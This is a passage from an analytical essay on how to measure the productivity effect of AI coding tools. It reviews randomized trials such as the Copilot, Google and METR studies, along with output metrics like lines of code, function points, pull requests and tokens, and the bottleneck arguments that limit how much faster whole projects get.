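Kemerer had raised the same problem about an earlier generation of tools. In the 1980s and early 1990s, vendors sold computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which helped developers design, write and document programs. Kemerer cited a study which found that, a year after their introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by a single group and 5% were widely used.

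He argued that this was partly because managers misunderstood the learning curve. A survey of more than 60 sites by Bruce Chew and colleagues suggested that the first projects with a new technology go worse than projects with the old one. Managers who expected productivity to hold steady at first and then rise might abandon the tool before its benefits appeared.

The traditional learning curve shows how much the timing of a measurement can matter. On an "80% curve", the cost of a unit falls to 80% of its previous level each time the number of units doubles. If the first project with a new tool costs 1.4 times as much as with the old method, the second costs 1.12 times as much, the fourth 0.90 times and the eighth 0.72 times. A study of the first project would find that the tool raises costs by 40%, while a study of the eighth would find that it cuts them by 28%.

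Forecasts differed on how long the initial fall in productivity would last with CASE tools. Kemerer collected estimates of the break-even point that ranged from about six months to more than a year, and to more than two years for a mixture of tools from different vendors. In one survey, over a third of the people who used the tools for the later stages of development claimed full proficiency within two months. The publication *CASE Outlook* predicted half the normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and 30% to 50% more after that. If this was right, a one-year study would find a 25% loss, and the organisation would not make up the lost work until 18 to 22 months after it adopted the tools.

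Kemerer thought some of the disagreement arose because the forecasts counted months, whereas people learn by completing projects. He had no measurements of his own. He proposed statistical models with accumulated experience as an input alongside labour and equipment, so that researchers could separate learning from the other effects.

He also described errors that favour a new tool. An organisation usually tries a tool first on one or two specially chosen projects, and if it asks for volunteers it will attract people who like new technology. People may also work harder because someone is watching them (the Hawthorne effect). A study that runs long enough for people to learn the tool may outlast the version it tests. AI coding tools change much faster than CASE tools did, so this last problem has become worse.

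### Three trials of AI coding tools

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the earliest and most quoted of these trials in May and June 2022 and reported it in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They tested GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, with 95 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, mostly from India and Pakistan. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. All of the participants wrote a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request and returned the right file or error message, without handling real network traffic. The researchers timed each participant until the program passed twelve automatic tests, which participants could see.

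Participants who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those who finished without it. That is 55.8% less time, or 2.26 times the speed. The confidence interval ran from 21% to 89% less time, or about 1.3 to 9 times the speed. Even the lower end would make the tool useful, but the trial could not estimate the size of the effect precisely.

The 55.8% figure is based only on the times of the 35 people in each group who finished. Because finishing came after random assignment, the two sets of finishers may have differed in skill. If slow programmers without Copilot were the most likely to give up, the trial understated the effect. The job posting offered $160 for finishing within 30 minutes and $20 for taking more than 150, so it rewarded only passing the tests quickly. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality. They worked for Microsoft, GitHub and the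 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Becker and colleagues add that a basic web server probably resembles a lot of the code that AI models learned from.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from the same task and looked for one closer to everyday work at Google, their employer. Their 96 participants, all full-time Google engineers, received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines. They had to turn it into a service that recorded messages from an invented product, and then update the build and test files to match. The code was new to all of them. Half of them, chosen at random, had three AI features in Google's own code editor, which completed code, adjusted pasted code to fit its new location and wrote code from a description.

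Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114, a reduction of 16%. After adjusting for seniority, how much people usually coded and other factors, Paradis and colleagues estimated a reduction of 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. They thought their result differed from the Copilot trial's mostly because of the participants, since a freelancing site attracts a wider range of skill than Google does. That is plausible, but the tool, the task and the pay also differed, and two trials are not enough to tell how much each difference contributed.

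The Google trial was also small for the effect it found. The logarithms of the times had a standard deviation of 0.69, compared with the 0.47 assumed in the previous section. By the same formula, 48 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a tool that cuts time by about a third. For the same chance of detecting a cut of one fifth, the trial would have needed more than 140 people per group.

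METR took the tasks for its trial from the participants' own work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as the first independent randomized trial in its collection. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether the developer could use AI, which allowed it on 136 tasks and barred it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work for the project's normal review and reported how long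 it had taken, including time spent on corrections the reviewer asked for.

Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour regardless of how fast they worked, because a bonus for each finished task might have encouraged them to split up their work or lower their standards. The developers recorded their screens, and a sample of the recordings showed that they had used AI in 3 of 54 tasks where they were not supposed to, and had not used it in 16% of the tasks where they could. Times taken from the recordings gave nearly the same result as the times developers reported.

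Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, although they believed AI had saved them time. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

| | Peng and colleagues | Paradis and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Mid-2022 | Mid-2024 | Early 2025 |
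| Tool | GitHub Copilot | Three features in Google's editor | Any AI tool, mostly Cursor |
| People | 95 freelancers | 96 Google engineers | 16 open-source developers |
| Task | One toy web server, written from scratch | One change to ten unfamiliar files | 246 tasks from their own projects |
| Chance assigned | People | People | Tasks |
| Change in time | 56% less | 21% less | 19% more |
| 95% interval | 21% to 89% less | 40% less to 3% more | 2% to 39% more |

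The tools and nearly everything else changed from one trial to the next, so the table doesn't establish that AI helps less as the work becomes more realistic and the people more expert, though the results fit that pattern. Coding agents have since overtaken the kinds of tool tested in the first two trials, so those trials now matter mainly as examples of how to design a trial.

### Objections to the METR trial

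Becker and colleagues studied only 16 developers. They calculated their main interval without grouping the tasks by developer, reasoning that the developers were not a random sample of any larger population. Grouping the tasks hardly changed the interval, and repeatedly resampling both developers and tasks made it somewhat wider. About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the result did not come from one or two unusual people. These findings are good evidence that AI slowed down these 16 developers. They do not show that other open-source developers would have been slower, because the participants were volunteers whom METR found through its own contacts and by approaching contributors to popular projects.

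Times for individual tasks were noisy. One participant, who maintains the JavaScript project jsdom, wrote on domenic.me about his 19 tasks. A task he had expected to take 30 minutes took more than four hours with AI, and he wondered whether the coin flips had been unlucky. He decided they had not, because his forecasts had been wrong in both directions with and without AI, and only the total over many tasks can show an effect.

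Critics also pointed out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR had trained everyone in Cursor's basic functions, and found a similar slowdown among those who had already used it. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference. The only developer known at first to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, which suggested a longer learning curve. After publication, a second developer reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including that person's tasks reduced the experienced group's gain from about 25% to about zero.

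These checks rule out a learning curve that lasts a few tasks. They cannot rule out one that takes months, like most of those forecast for CASE tools, because the developers averaged only eight or nine AI-allowed tasks each, or roughly 17 hours of work. The jsdom maintainer doubted that inexperience explained much, since he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. But he also thought that writing custom instructions and tools for it might have been worthwhile if he could have used the agent every day, though not for nine tasks.

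METR largely agreed with its critics about how familiarity with the code affected the result. Developers rated beforehand how much experience they had with each kind of task, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Several found it useful where they had little experience. One, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. On projects they had maintained for years, developers already knew things that the AI did not, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for long-standing users. On jsdom, which reproduces parts of a web browser, a model kept trying to add a numerical constant in a style that the official web specifications had dropped. Becker and colleagues therefore warned that their result might not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code, where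 AI could well save a lot of time.

Some readers objected that the models were out of date. METR replied that most of the developers had used the best models available and had done most of the work in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4. That justifies treating the trial as a measurement of early 2025 only. METR's second trial, which used newer tools, suggested that AI saved time. The jsdom maintainer also noted that the first trial had people work on one task at a time, so it could not measure the approach he considered more promising, running several agents at once and reviewing their work as it came in.

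### Fixed tasks and self-chosen tasks

When a study gives everyone the same task, researchers don't have to estimate its difficulty and can use automatic tests to determine when it is finished. Others can repeat the study with a newer tool. But each person can do the task only once, so researchers must randomize people rather than tasks, which requires far more participants.

The greater problem with using a single fixed task is that the result may not apply to other tasks. The tool's effect varies from task to task, and adding participants does not reduce the error this introduces. Suppose that the effect varies between tasks as much as the previous section assumed it varies between developers, again around an average time ratio of 0.80. Even with an unlimited number of participants, a trial of one randomly chosen task would then have about a one in three chance of getting a ratio below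 0.65 or above 0.98. Its confidence interval would be extremely narrow and would probably miss 0.80. Researchers also choose a task that fits into an afternoon and that a test can mark, rather than choosing one at random.

Letting developers bring their own tasks gives a study plenty of real work to measure. METR used this approach, and could also compare each developer's work with and without AI because no task appeared twice. But it had to rely on developers' time forecasts to adjust for difficulty, and it had less control over what each task involved. A developer with AI might write more tests or add a refinement, which would make the task take longer without making the developer less productive. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the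 others. METR fixed the list of tasks before randomly deciding which ones allowed AI, so AI could not affect which tasks were included. It could still affect how much developers did for each one.

Self-chosen tasks are not necessarily typical either. METR's two-hour limit meant that the tasks were, in one developer's words, "sampled from the small end". They also left out other parts of the job, such as reviewing colleagues' code and discussing designs. Developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because they turned out to be too hard. Because people list the work they already have in mind, such a trial also leaves out work that becomes worth doing only once AI reduces the effort, so it measures speed uplift but misses part of value uplift.

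The choice of tasks can change the result even within a single trial. Becker and colleagues grouped their tasks by how much time the developers had expected AI to save. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had expected to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down most where they had expected to save least. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but if METR had asked only for tasks that suited AI, it might well have reported no slowdown.

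Researchers can reduce the problem without a list of all programming tasks. They can ask each developer to list everything they plan to do in the next month, sample that list at random, and record each task's size and type before assigning AI. They can then report separate effects for short and long tasks, or for familiar and unfamiliar code, and weight the overall effect by hours. Where they have to use fixed tasks, they can deliberately vary the difficulty and assign it at random, as Arisholm and colleagues did with two coffee-machine programs.

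## Counting output: lines, function points, commits and pull requests

When everyone in a study does the same task, researchers can time it. A company that wants to know whether a tool helped its developers over six months of ordinary work cannot do this, because no two developers did the same things. It has to count what they produced. Every common count can rise even when people get no more done, and some fall when people get more done.

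### Why lines of code mislead

In 1978 Capers Jones, then at IBM, described a paradox. Lines of code per month, the standard measure of productivity at the time, falls when programmers move to a better language. In an invented example, a team builds the same feature twice. In a low-level language, in which programmers spell out almost every step, the feature takes 10,000 lines and 15 months of work. In a high-level language it takes 3,000 lines and 8 months. The effort has nearly halved, but output has dropped from about 667 lines a month to 375, so the team looks 44% less productive.

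The paradox arises because much of the work does not depend on the language. Suppose that requirements, design and documentation take 5 months in both versions, and that programmers write 1,000 lines a month in either language. Coding then takes 10 months in one version and 3 in the other. If L is the number of lines, the team's output in lines per month is

L / (5 + L/1000)

This number rises with L whether or not the extra lines do anything useful. The same team would score 952 lines a month if it used 100,000 lines for the feature.

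Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, gave figures from a consulting study of a telephone switching system with versions in ten languages. Four of them show the pattern:

| Language | Months of work | Lines per month | Function points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 782 | 480 | 1.92 |
| C | 461 | 414 | 3.26 |
| C++ | 294 | 281 | 5.10 |
| Smalltalk | 195 | 162 | 7.71 |

Ranking all ten languages by lines per month exactly reverses the right order. According to Jones, managers at the telecommunications company had resisted newer languages because the old ones scored better on the managers' own line counts. The last column gets the order right because Jones assigned every version the same 1,500 function points, so the column only restates the months of work.

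Measures of quality can fail in the same way. In another of Jones's examples, the same program has 65 defects when written in 2,000 lines of C and 50 when written in 1,000 lines of Java. The Java version has fewer defects but more per thousand lines. He found a similar problem with cost per defect. If preparing and running a round of tests costs $2,000 and each repair costs about $379, a round that finds 50 defects costs $419 per defect, and a round that finds one costs $2,379. A tool that prevented defects would therefore make each remaining one look more expensive.

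Jones called it professional malpractice to use lines of code for economic analysis, though he accepted them for narrower purposes such as measuring coding speed. Entropic Thoughts' *Lines of code are useful* defends the measure with studies in which a plain line count predicted outcomes about as well as elaborate measures of complexity, including one of more than 70,000 small C programs. Both views can be right, because lines are a decent measure of program size within one language, but a bigger program is not necessarily a greater achievement.

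Jones described how line counts hide the benefit of a better language, which needs fewer lines for the same feature. AI tools create the opposite danger, because line counts overstate productivity if a tool makes code wordier. The extra code that METR's developers wrote with AI would have looked like higher output, although their tasks took longer.

### Function points

Albrecht introduced function points at IBM in 1979 so that a program would have the same size whatever language it was written in. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the procedure. A counter lists the program's inputs, outputs and look-ups, the data sets it maintains and the data sets it reads from other programs. The counter then rates each item's complexity as low, average or high and gives it between 3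 and 15 points. For example, a printed report that draws five pieces of data from two files is an output of average complexity and gets 5 points.

The counter then scores 14 general characteristics of the program, such as complex processing and ease of installation, from 0 to 5, and adjusts the total:

adjusted points = unadjusted points × (0.65 + 0.01 × sum of the 14 scores)

Suppose a small ordering program maintains two average data sets at 10 points each and has four average inputs at 4 points, three average reports at 5 and two average look-ups at 4, for a total of 59 points. If the 14 scores add up to 40, the multiplier is 1.05 and the final count is about 62. The multiplier can range from 0.65 to 1.35, so these judgements alone could double a count.

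The two versions of the invented feature would have the same number of function points, which removes the paradox. But the method depends on people applying the rules consistently. Low and Jeffery had 22 experienced counters work from the same specifications for two small programs. The standard deviation of their counts was 46% of the average for one program and 34% for the other. Connolley, whose thesis Chris Kemerer supervised, suspected that the counters had used different rulebooks, so he asked members of the International Function Point Users Group to count real programs from their own companies. He obtained two independent counts under the same rules for 29 programs. Each count was about 10% away from the pair's average, and the correlation between the two was 0.91. Kemerer published the research as *Reliability of Function Points Measurement, A Field Experiment* (1993).

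Kemerer and Connolley's result is better than critics had feared, but two counts that are each 10% from their average are 20% apart, as with 90 and 110. Both counters worked for the same company and probably shared its habits, whereas Low and Jeffery had found large differences between organisations. Agreement was much worse for some parts of the count, with errors of 48% for data read from other programs, but the errors partly cancelled in the total. Jones, who favours function points, later wrote in *Read About the Universal Software Metric* that certified counters usually agree within 5%. He also wrote that they count roughly 500 points a day and that people almost never count systems larger than 10,000 points.

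Even perfect agreement on the count would not make function points a good measure of work. Shape of Code's *Accuracy of Function Point estimates* (2023) analysed 492 projects from three companies. After fitting a separate curve for each company, it found that about a third of projects would still cost more than 2.3 times what their function points implied, or less than 1/2.3 of it. Developers' ordinary time estimates did slightly better, with a factor of two. Cost also rose more slowly than size, roughly in proportion to function points raised to the power 0.8, so a project ten times as large would cost only 6.3 times as much. A company that moved to projects ten times as large would seem to get 58% more function points for its money without anyone working better.

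Comparisons over time can run into this problem. Connolley cites a study by Behrens of 24 projects, in which the average hours per function point fell 49%, from 18.3 in 1980 to 9.4 in 1981. Relative to the hours a model estimated for the projects, the drop was only 26%.

### When the count becomes a target

The software that stores a company's code records commits and pull requests automatically, which makes them convenient for research and for setting goals. In *Measuring developer productivity?*, Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, and Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, warn about using them to set goals. They argue that attaching money and status to a measure leads people to find creative ways of raising it, even at the expense of results that everyone agrees matter. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

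Programmers have always been able to raise their output counts without doing more useful work. Someone judged by lines can spread one instruction over several lines, and someone judged by pull requests can submit one change in five pieces. They can also neglect work the measure leaves out, such as helping a colleague or deleting code nobody needs. Coding agents make such tricks almost effortless, because a developer can ask for the change in five pieces.

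This can spoil even a randomized trial. Suppose a company tells all its developers to double their pull requests and gives a random half of them an AI tool. Both groups have the same reason to split up their work, but the tool makes splitting easier. The AI group will submit more pull requests. Because the groups were assigned at random, researchers can correctly attribute the difference to the tool, but some of it will be only extra splitting.

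### Several measures, or one number for managers

One response is to use several measures and check a gain in one against the others. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues (2021) proposed five kinds in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Pull requests, for instance, count as activity, and the reliability of the finished software counts as performance. They recommended using at least three kinds, including a measure that developers report themselves. A team that doubled its pull requests while its software failed more often would then not look twice as productive.

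Different measures give different results. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Roughly 86% were satisfied with it, but about 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34, and nearly 400 developers were very satisfied even though they reported saving half an hour a week or less. In interviews, developers also mentioned effects that neither question covered, including whether they were still building their own expertise.

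When several measures disagree, somebody has to decide what to conclude, and a vendor or an enthusiastic manager can pick whichever rose. Using more measures also makes it more likely that at least one will rise by chance. If a tool has no effect on five unrelated measures, and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference.

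In August 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*. The article combined SPACE and DORA, a set of measures of how often and how reliably teams release software, with four additions of its own. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, lists the four as time spent in the "inner" and "outer" loops of development, a benchmark called the Developer Velocity Index, an analysis of contributions and a talent score. The inner loop covers writing and testing code, and the outer loop covers getting that code into use. According to Commoncog's *Beck's Measurement Model*, the talent score reflects individual knowledge, skills and abilities. McKinsey said that nearly 20 companies had used its approach.

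Beck and Orosz replied two weeks later. They divide software work into effort, output, outcomes and impact. A developer's hours are effort, and a new feature is output. If customers then behave differently, that is an outcome, and if the company earns more, that is impact. In the second part of their reply, they objected that McKinsey measured only activity, which is not productivity from a business's point of view, and ignored the costs and risks of measuring it.

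Managers also have a reasonable case, because they must decide how many engineers to hire and whether to pay for AI tools, and other departments can justify their budgets with numbers. Beck and Orosz conceded part of this. *Measuring developer productivity?* (Hasnain, 2023) quotes them as writing that the industry should admit it has done much worse than others, such as sales, at measuring individual productivity. If engineers offer no numbers, managers will rely on impressions or on whatever their software happens to record.

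The critics' objections are strongest against scoring individual developers, which most of these decisions do not require. A company choosing whether to buy an AI tool needs only the average difference between groups with and without it. It can randomly choose who gets the tool first, compare the groups' totals, and promise not to use the figures in pay reviews, which gives developers much less reason to inflate them.

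### Pull requests in three company trials

Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large anonymous company each ran a trial that gave randomly selected developers access to GitHub Copilot, then still mainly an autocomplete tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers. It measured completed tasks mainly by weekly pull requests and estimated that using Copilot increased them by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

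The interval is wide for such a large study partly because many people did not use the tool. Roughly 30% to 40% of the engineers never tried it, and less experienced developers took it up more often. The 26% is therefore an estimate for the people who used Copilot because they had access to it. If access raises the share of users by 40 percentage points, a 26% effect on users appears as a difference of only about 10% between the groups, and detecting it takes about six times as many developers as with full uptake. Each of the three trials was too noisy to be informative by itself. Less experienced developers also gained more, so the average might not hold for a company with mostly senior staff.

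The estimated effect also depended on what was counted. Commits rose by about 14% (interval −6% to 33%) and compilations by about 38% (interval 14% to 63%). These intervals overlap so much that all three effects could be equal. But compiling is the weakest sign of finished work, since developers may compile more often to check suggestions that turn out to be wrong.

A pull request has no fixed size either. If Copilot made the average pull request 21% smaller, 26% more of them would contain the same total amount of work as before. Merging a pull request also does not mean the software has reached anyone outside the company. The 26% increase is good evidence that Copilot changed what developers submitted in 2022 and 2023, but weaker evidence of how much more they achieved.

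### A review of 45 papers

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers, its term for anything a study uses as a sign of productivity or something related to it. A typical paper used about five. Even papers that used the same marker often could not be compared directly. For example, some measured completion time in minutes, while others asked developers to rate on a scale whether they had worked faster, so their results can be compared only by whether they show a gain or a loss.

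Wittig and colleagues also counted the confounders discussed in the 27 papers that studied productivity directly. The median paper discussed one, and 12 papers discussed none. The 27 papers covered 44 different confounders altogether, but 21 of these appeared only in METR's 2025 paper.

Results were more favourable where the evidence was weaker:

| Kind of result | Positive | No effect | Negative |
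|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency described by the researchers | 82% | 6% | 13% |
| Statistical test | 54% | 32% | 13% |
| Opinion of developers | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measurement | 55% | 30% | 14% |

The first two rows classify results by how researchers reported them, and the last two classify the same results by where the data came from. The remaining few percent were mixed. Some questionnaires bias the answers. For instance, developers who disagree that an AI tool has improved their productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed them down.

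The rows for described tendencies and statistical tests have the same share of negative results, but the tests have many more results with no effect. Another explanation for this gap is that Wittig and colleagues classified tested results by whether they were significant, so a small study that found a 20% gain with a wide interval could count as showing no effect. Some of the 32% may therefore be real gains that the studies were too small to detect. Wittig and colleagues also pooled several results from the same papers, and they describe their tests as exploratory. The comparison is a good reason to distrust casual reports of success, but it does not show that the tools fail to help about half the time.

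### Tokens

Some studies in the review measured how much people used AI, such as how often they turned to it or how much of its code they accepted. The equivalent measure for coding agents is the number of tokens used. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. An employer that wants its staff to adopt AI may be tempted to rank them by token use.

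Tokens are an input, like hours, so they belong in the denominator of a productivity ratio. Suppose one developer describes a fault precisely and the agent repairs it with 50,000 tokens. Another gives vague instructions, lets the agent fail several times and needs 600,000 tokens for the same repair. A ranking by tokens puts the second developer ahead, although the company has paid twelve times as much for the same result. Token counts are also the easiest of these measures to inflate, because anyone can tell an agent to reread an entire project or set several agents to work on something useless. Even without gaming, people with harder problems will tend to use more tokens, so a correlation between tokens and achievement would not show that the tokens caused the achievement.

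Token counts are still useful in trials. Researchers need to know who in the AI group used the tool, whether anyone in the other group did, and what it cost, and usage logs are a more reliable source for this than people's memories.

### What a sound output measure requires

A study of uplift needs one unit of output to represent the same amount of work with and without the tool. Researchers can check this by drawing a random sample of pull requests from both groups, removing any sign of AI use, and asking experienced developers to judge how much work each one contains and whether it is good enough to keep. If the AI group submits 26% more pull requests but they contain 15% less work on average, its output is only 7% higher.

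When people judge output, two of them should score the same items separately. The 20% gap between function point counters would make a comparison of one project before and after a new tool unreliable. Most of this error would average out over hundreds of projects, but only if the counters did not know which projects had used AI. Otherwise, their errors might consistently favor one group.

Researchers also need to choose their main measure before seeing the data, and to report the others as secondary. Participants should not gain anything by raising the main measure.

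The measure should include the work that the tool creates for other people. If developers with AI submit more code, their colleagues have more to review. When those colleagues are in the group without AI, the extra reviewing lowers their output and makes the tool look better than it is. Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI keeps most of the extra reviewing within the group that caused it. The trial then needs enough teams, because a team of ten counts more like one participant than ten.

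Researchers can also wait a few months and count only the changes still in use. This stops developers from getting credit for code that their colleagues soon had to undo, but it delays the result and doesn't correct for people splitting their work into smaller pieces.

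## From code written to software released

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks argued that no single new tool or method would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided their work into an essential part, deciding exactly what a program should do and how its pieces should fit together, and an accidental part, expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting the result to run. In his view, high-level languages and time-sharing had helped so much because they removed accidental difficulties, which left fewer for the next tool to remove. Eliminating the accidental part would give a tenfold gain only if it took up more than nine tenths of all effort, and Brooks doubted that it did.

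### How much a faster step speeds up the whole

Suppose coding takes up a share s of the total time and a tool makes coding k times as fast. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes infinitely fast, the other 70% remains, so the whole process becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

| Coding's share of the time | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
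|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |

Brooks's own rule of thumb for scheduling gave one sixth of the time to coding, a third to planning and half to testing. The 30% is close to a more recent estimate by the consulting firm Bain, which put writing and testing code at 25–35% of the work of developing software, according to the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

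The formula assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding became instant but everything else took 20% longer, because people had more code to check, the whole project would be only 1.19 times as fast. The rest could also take less time. Brooks recommended building quick prototypes to find out what customers want, so a tool that speeds up prototyping could shorten the essential part too. The share s is really the share of the work that the tool can do, so it is larger for coding agents, which also run tests and fix errors, than for autocomplete.

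### From commits to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues looked for this effect in the public work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared six measures of output, from lines of code to releases. They dated each developer's adoption of AI tools from Microsoft's records of Copilot use or from traces of the tools, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads.

People often adopt a tool at a busy time, so the researchers matched each adopter only with developers from a year earlier who had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week for tools whose adoption they dated from Microsoft's records. Among those candidates, they picked the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. They measured each developer's output relative to their own earlier average, then subtracted the matched developer's change from the adopter's.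 Their main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because most tools produced a burst of experimentation at first.

The table gives the percentage increase at each stage. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents work alone. The last column shows the same calculation for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

| Output per week | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three | Docker |
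|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 | 183 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 | 68 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 | 23 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 | 22 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 | 4 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 | 12 |

A 180% increase in commits goes with a 50% increase in the number of different projects a developer contributed to in a week, and a 30% increase in releases.

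The combined column adds up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately, the first on people who started using autocomplete in 2022 and the others on people who started using agents in 2025. It also averages each developer's percentage change, which gives a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although their total rises by only 11%. Less active developers in the study gained much more in percentage terms. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%.

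The release analysis includes only about 12% of the agent adoptions in the commit analysis, because developers with no releases before adoption have no baseline for comparison. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but by about 1% or less among users of Copilot's supervised agent and of Codex. The 30% total counts the direct contribution of autonomous agents as zero, because these agents cannot publish a release themselves. It counts their users' releases under supervised agents.

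The researchers used Docker to check how large an effect can look when people adopt a tool at a busy time. They identified its users much as they identified Claude Code's, from a configuration file. They treat the Docker estimate as an upper limit on this bias, because Docker may also help people work faster. For commits, the check is reassuring, since the 109% estimate for agents is far above Docker's 23%, but it is much less reassuring for releases. Docker's users increased their releases by 12%, more than autocomplete's users did and over half as much as the users of supervised agents. If all of Docker's effect were bias, and both of the release estimates contained it, the 30% would shrink to about 6%. That is an extreme assumption, but the true effect on releases could well be below 30%. A second check used GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI, but its estimate of 7.5% for releases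 had a standard error of 15 points, which is too imprecise to help.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google Play's numbers recovered somewhat after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. People did not use more new apps in any of the marketplaces, as measured by ratings or downloads in the first three months.

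On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not serve people's tastes better either. That seems too strong, because the number of new apps that found some audience probably rose. The share with at least ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but a 50% increase in new apps is enough to offset that, and the monthly number of new apps at least doubled by April 2026. As they acknowledge, even good apps may go unnoticed because people have limited attention.

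### A model of the bottleneck

To explain why the gains shrink, the researchers modelled software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to include. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

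The weight θ measures how much the stage depends on output from the previous one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a large enough supply of code can make up for any shortage of reviewers. As σ approaches zero, the stage needs code and human effort in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra effort.

In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights on AI output and human effort (θ = 0.5), their σ estimate of 0.25 implies that doubling the AI output raises the total by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises the total by 26%, and so does making it unlimited. This ceiling depends heavily on σ, and would be 100% if σ were 0.5 and 700% if σ were 0.75.

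Demirer and colleagues' model has six stages and a fitted θ of 0.75. They started from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, because autocomplete helps only with writing code, and chose the θ and σ that best matched the five later measures. The fitted model predicts that releases rise by 9.1%, close to the measured 10%, and unlimited code would raise that prediction only to 9.5%. In this model, autocomplete therefore produces nearly all the gain in releases that more code alone can produce, and any larger gain has to come from help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues say such help explains why supervised agents increased commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts.

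The estimate of 0.25 is less solid than the fit suggests. It comes from five data points and assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage. It also starts from the increase in lines of code, which was 183% among Docker's users, almost as much as among autocomplete's users. The researchers call the model highly stylized and the exercise suggestive.

The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas in Brooks's calculation programmers who finish coding sooner spend the time they save on the rest of the job. With σ near zero, unlimited code would bring almost no gain in the model, but Brooks's formula would still give 1.43 times the speed if coding had been 30% of the work. The 26% ceiling therefore describes an organisation in which nobody changes what they do, but in practice a company can ask its programmers to write less code and review more.

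### Finished work in 718 companies

GitHub's public projects leave out most software that companies build for their customers or for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies this software using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and items in Jira, a program for managing tasks.

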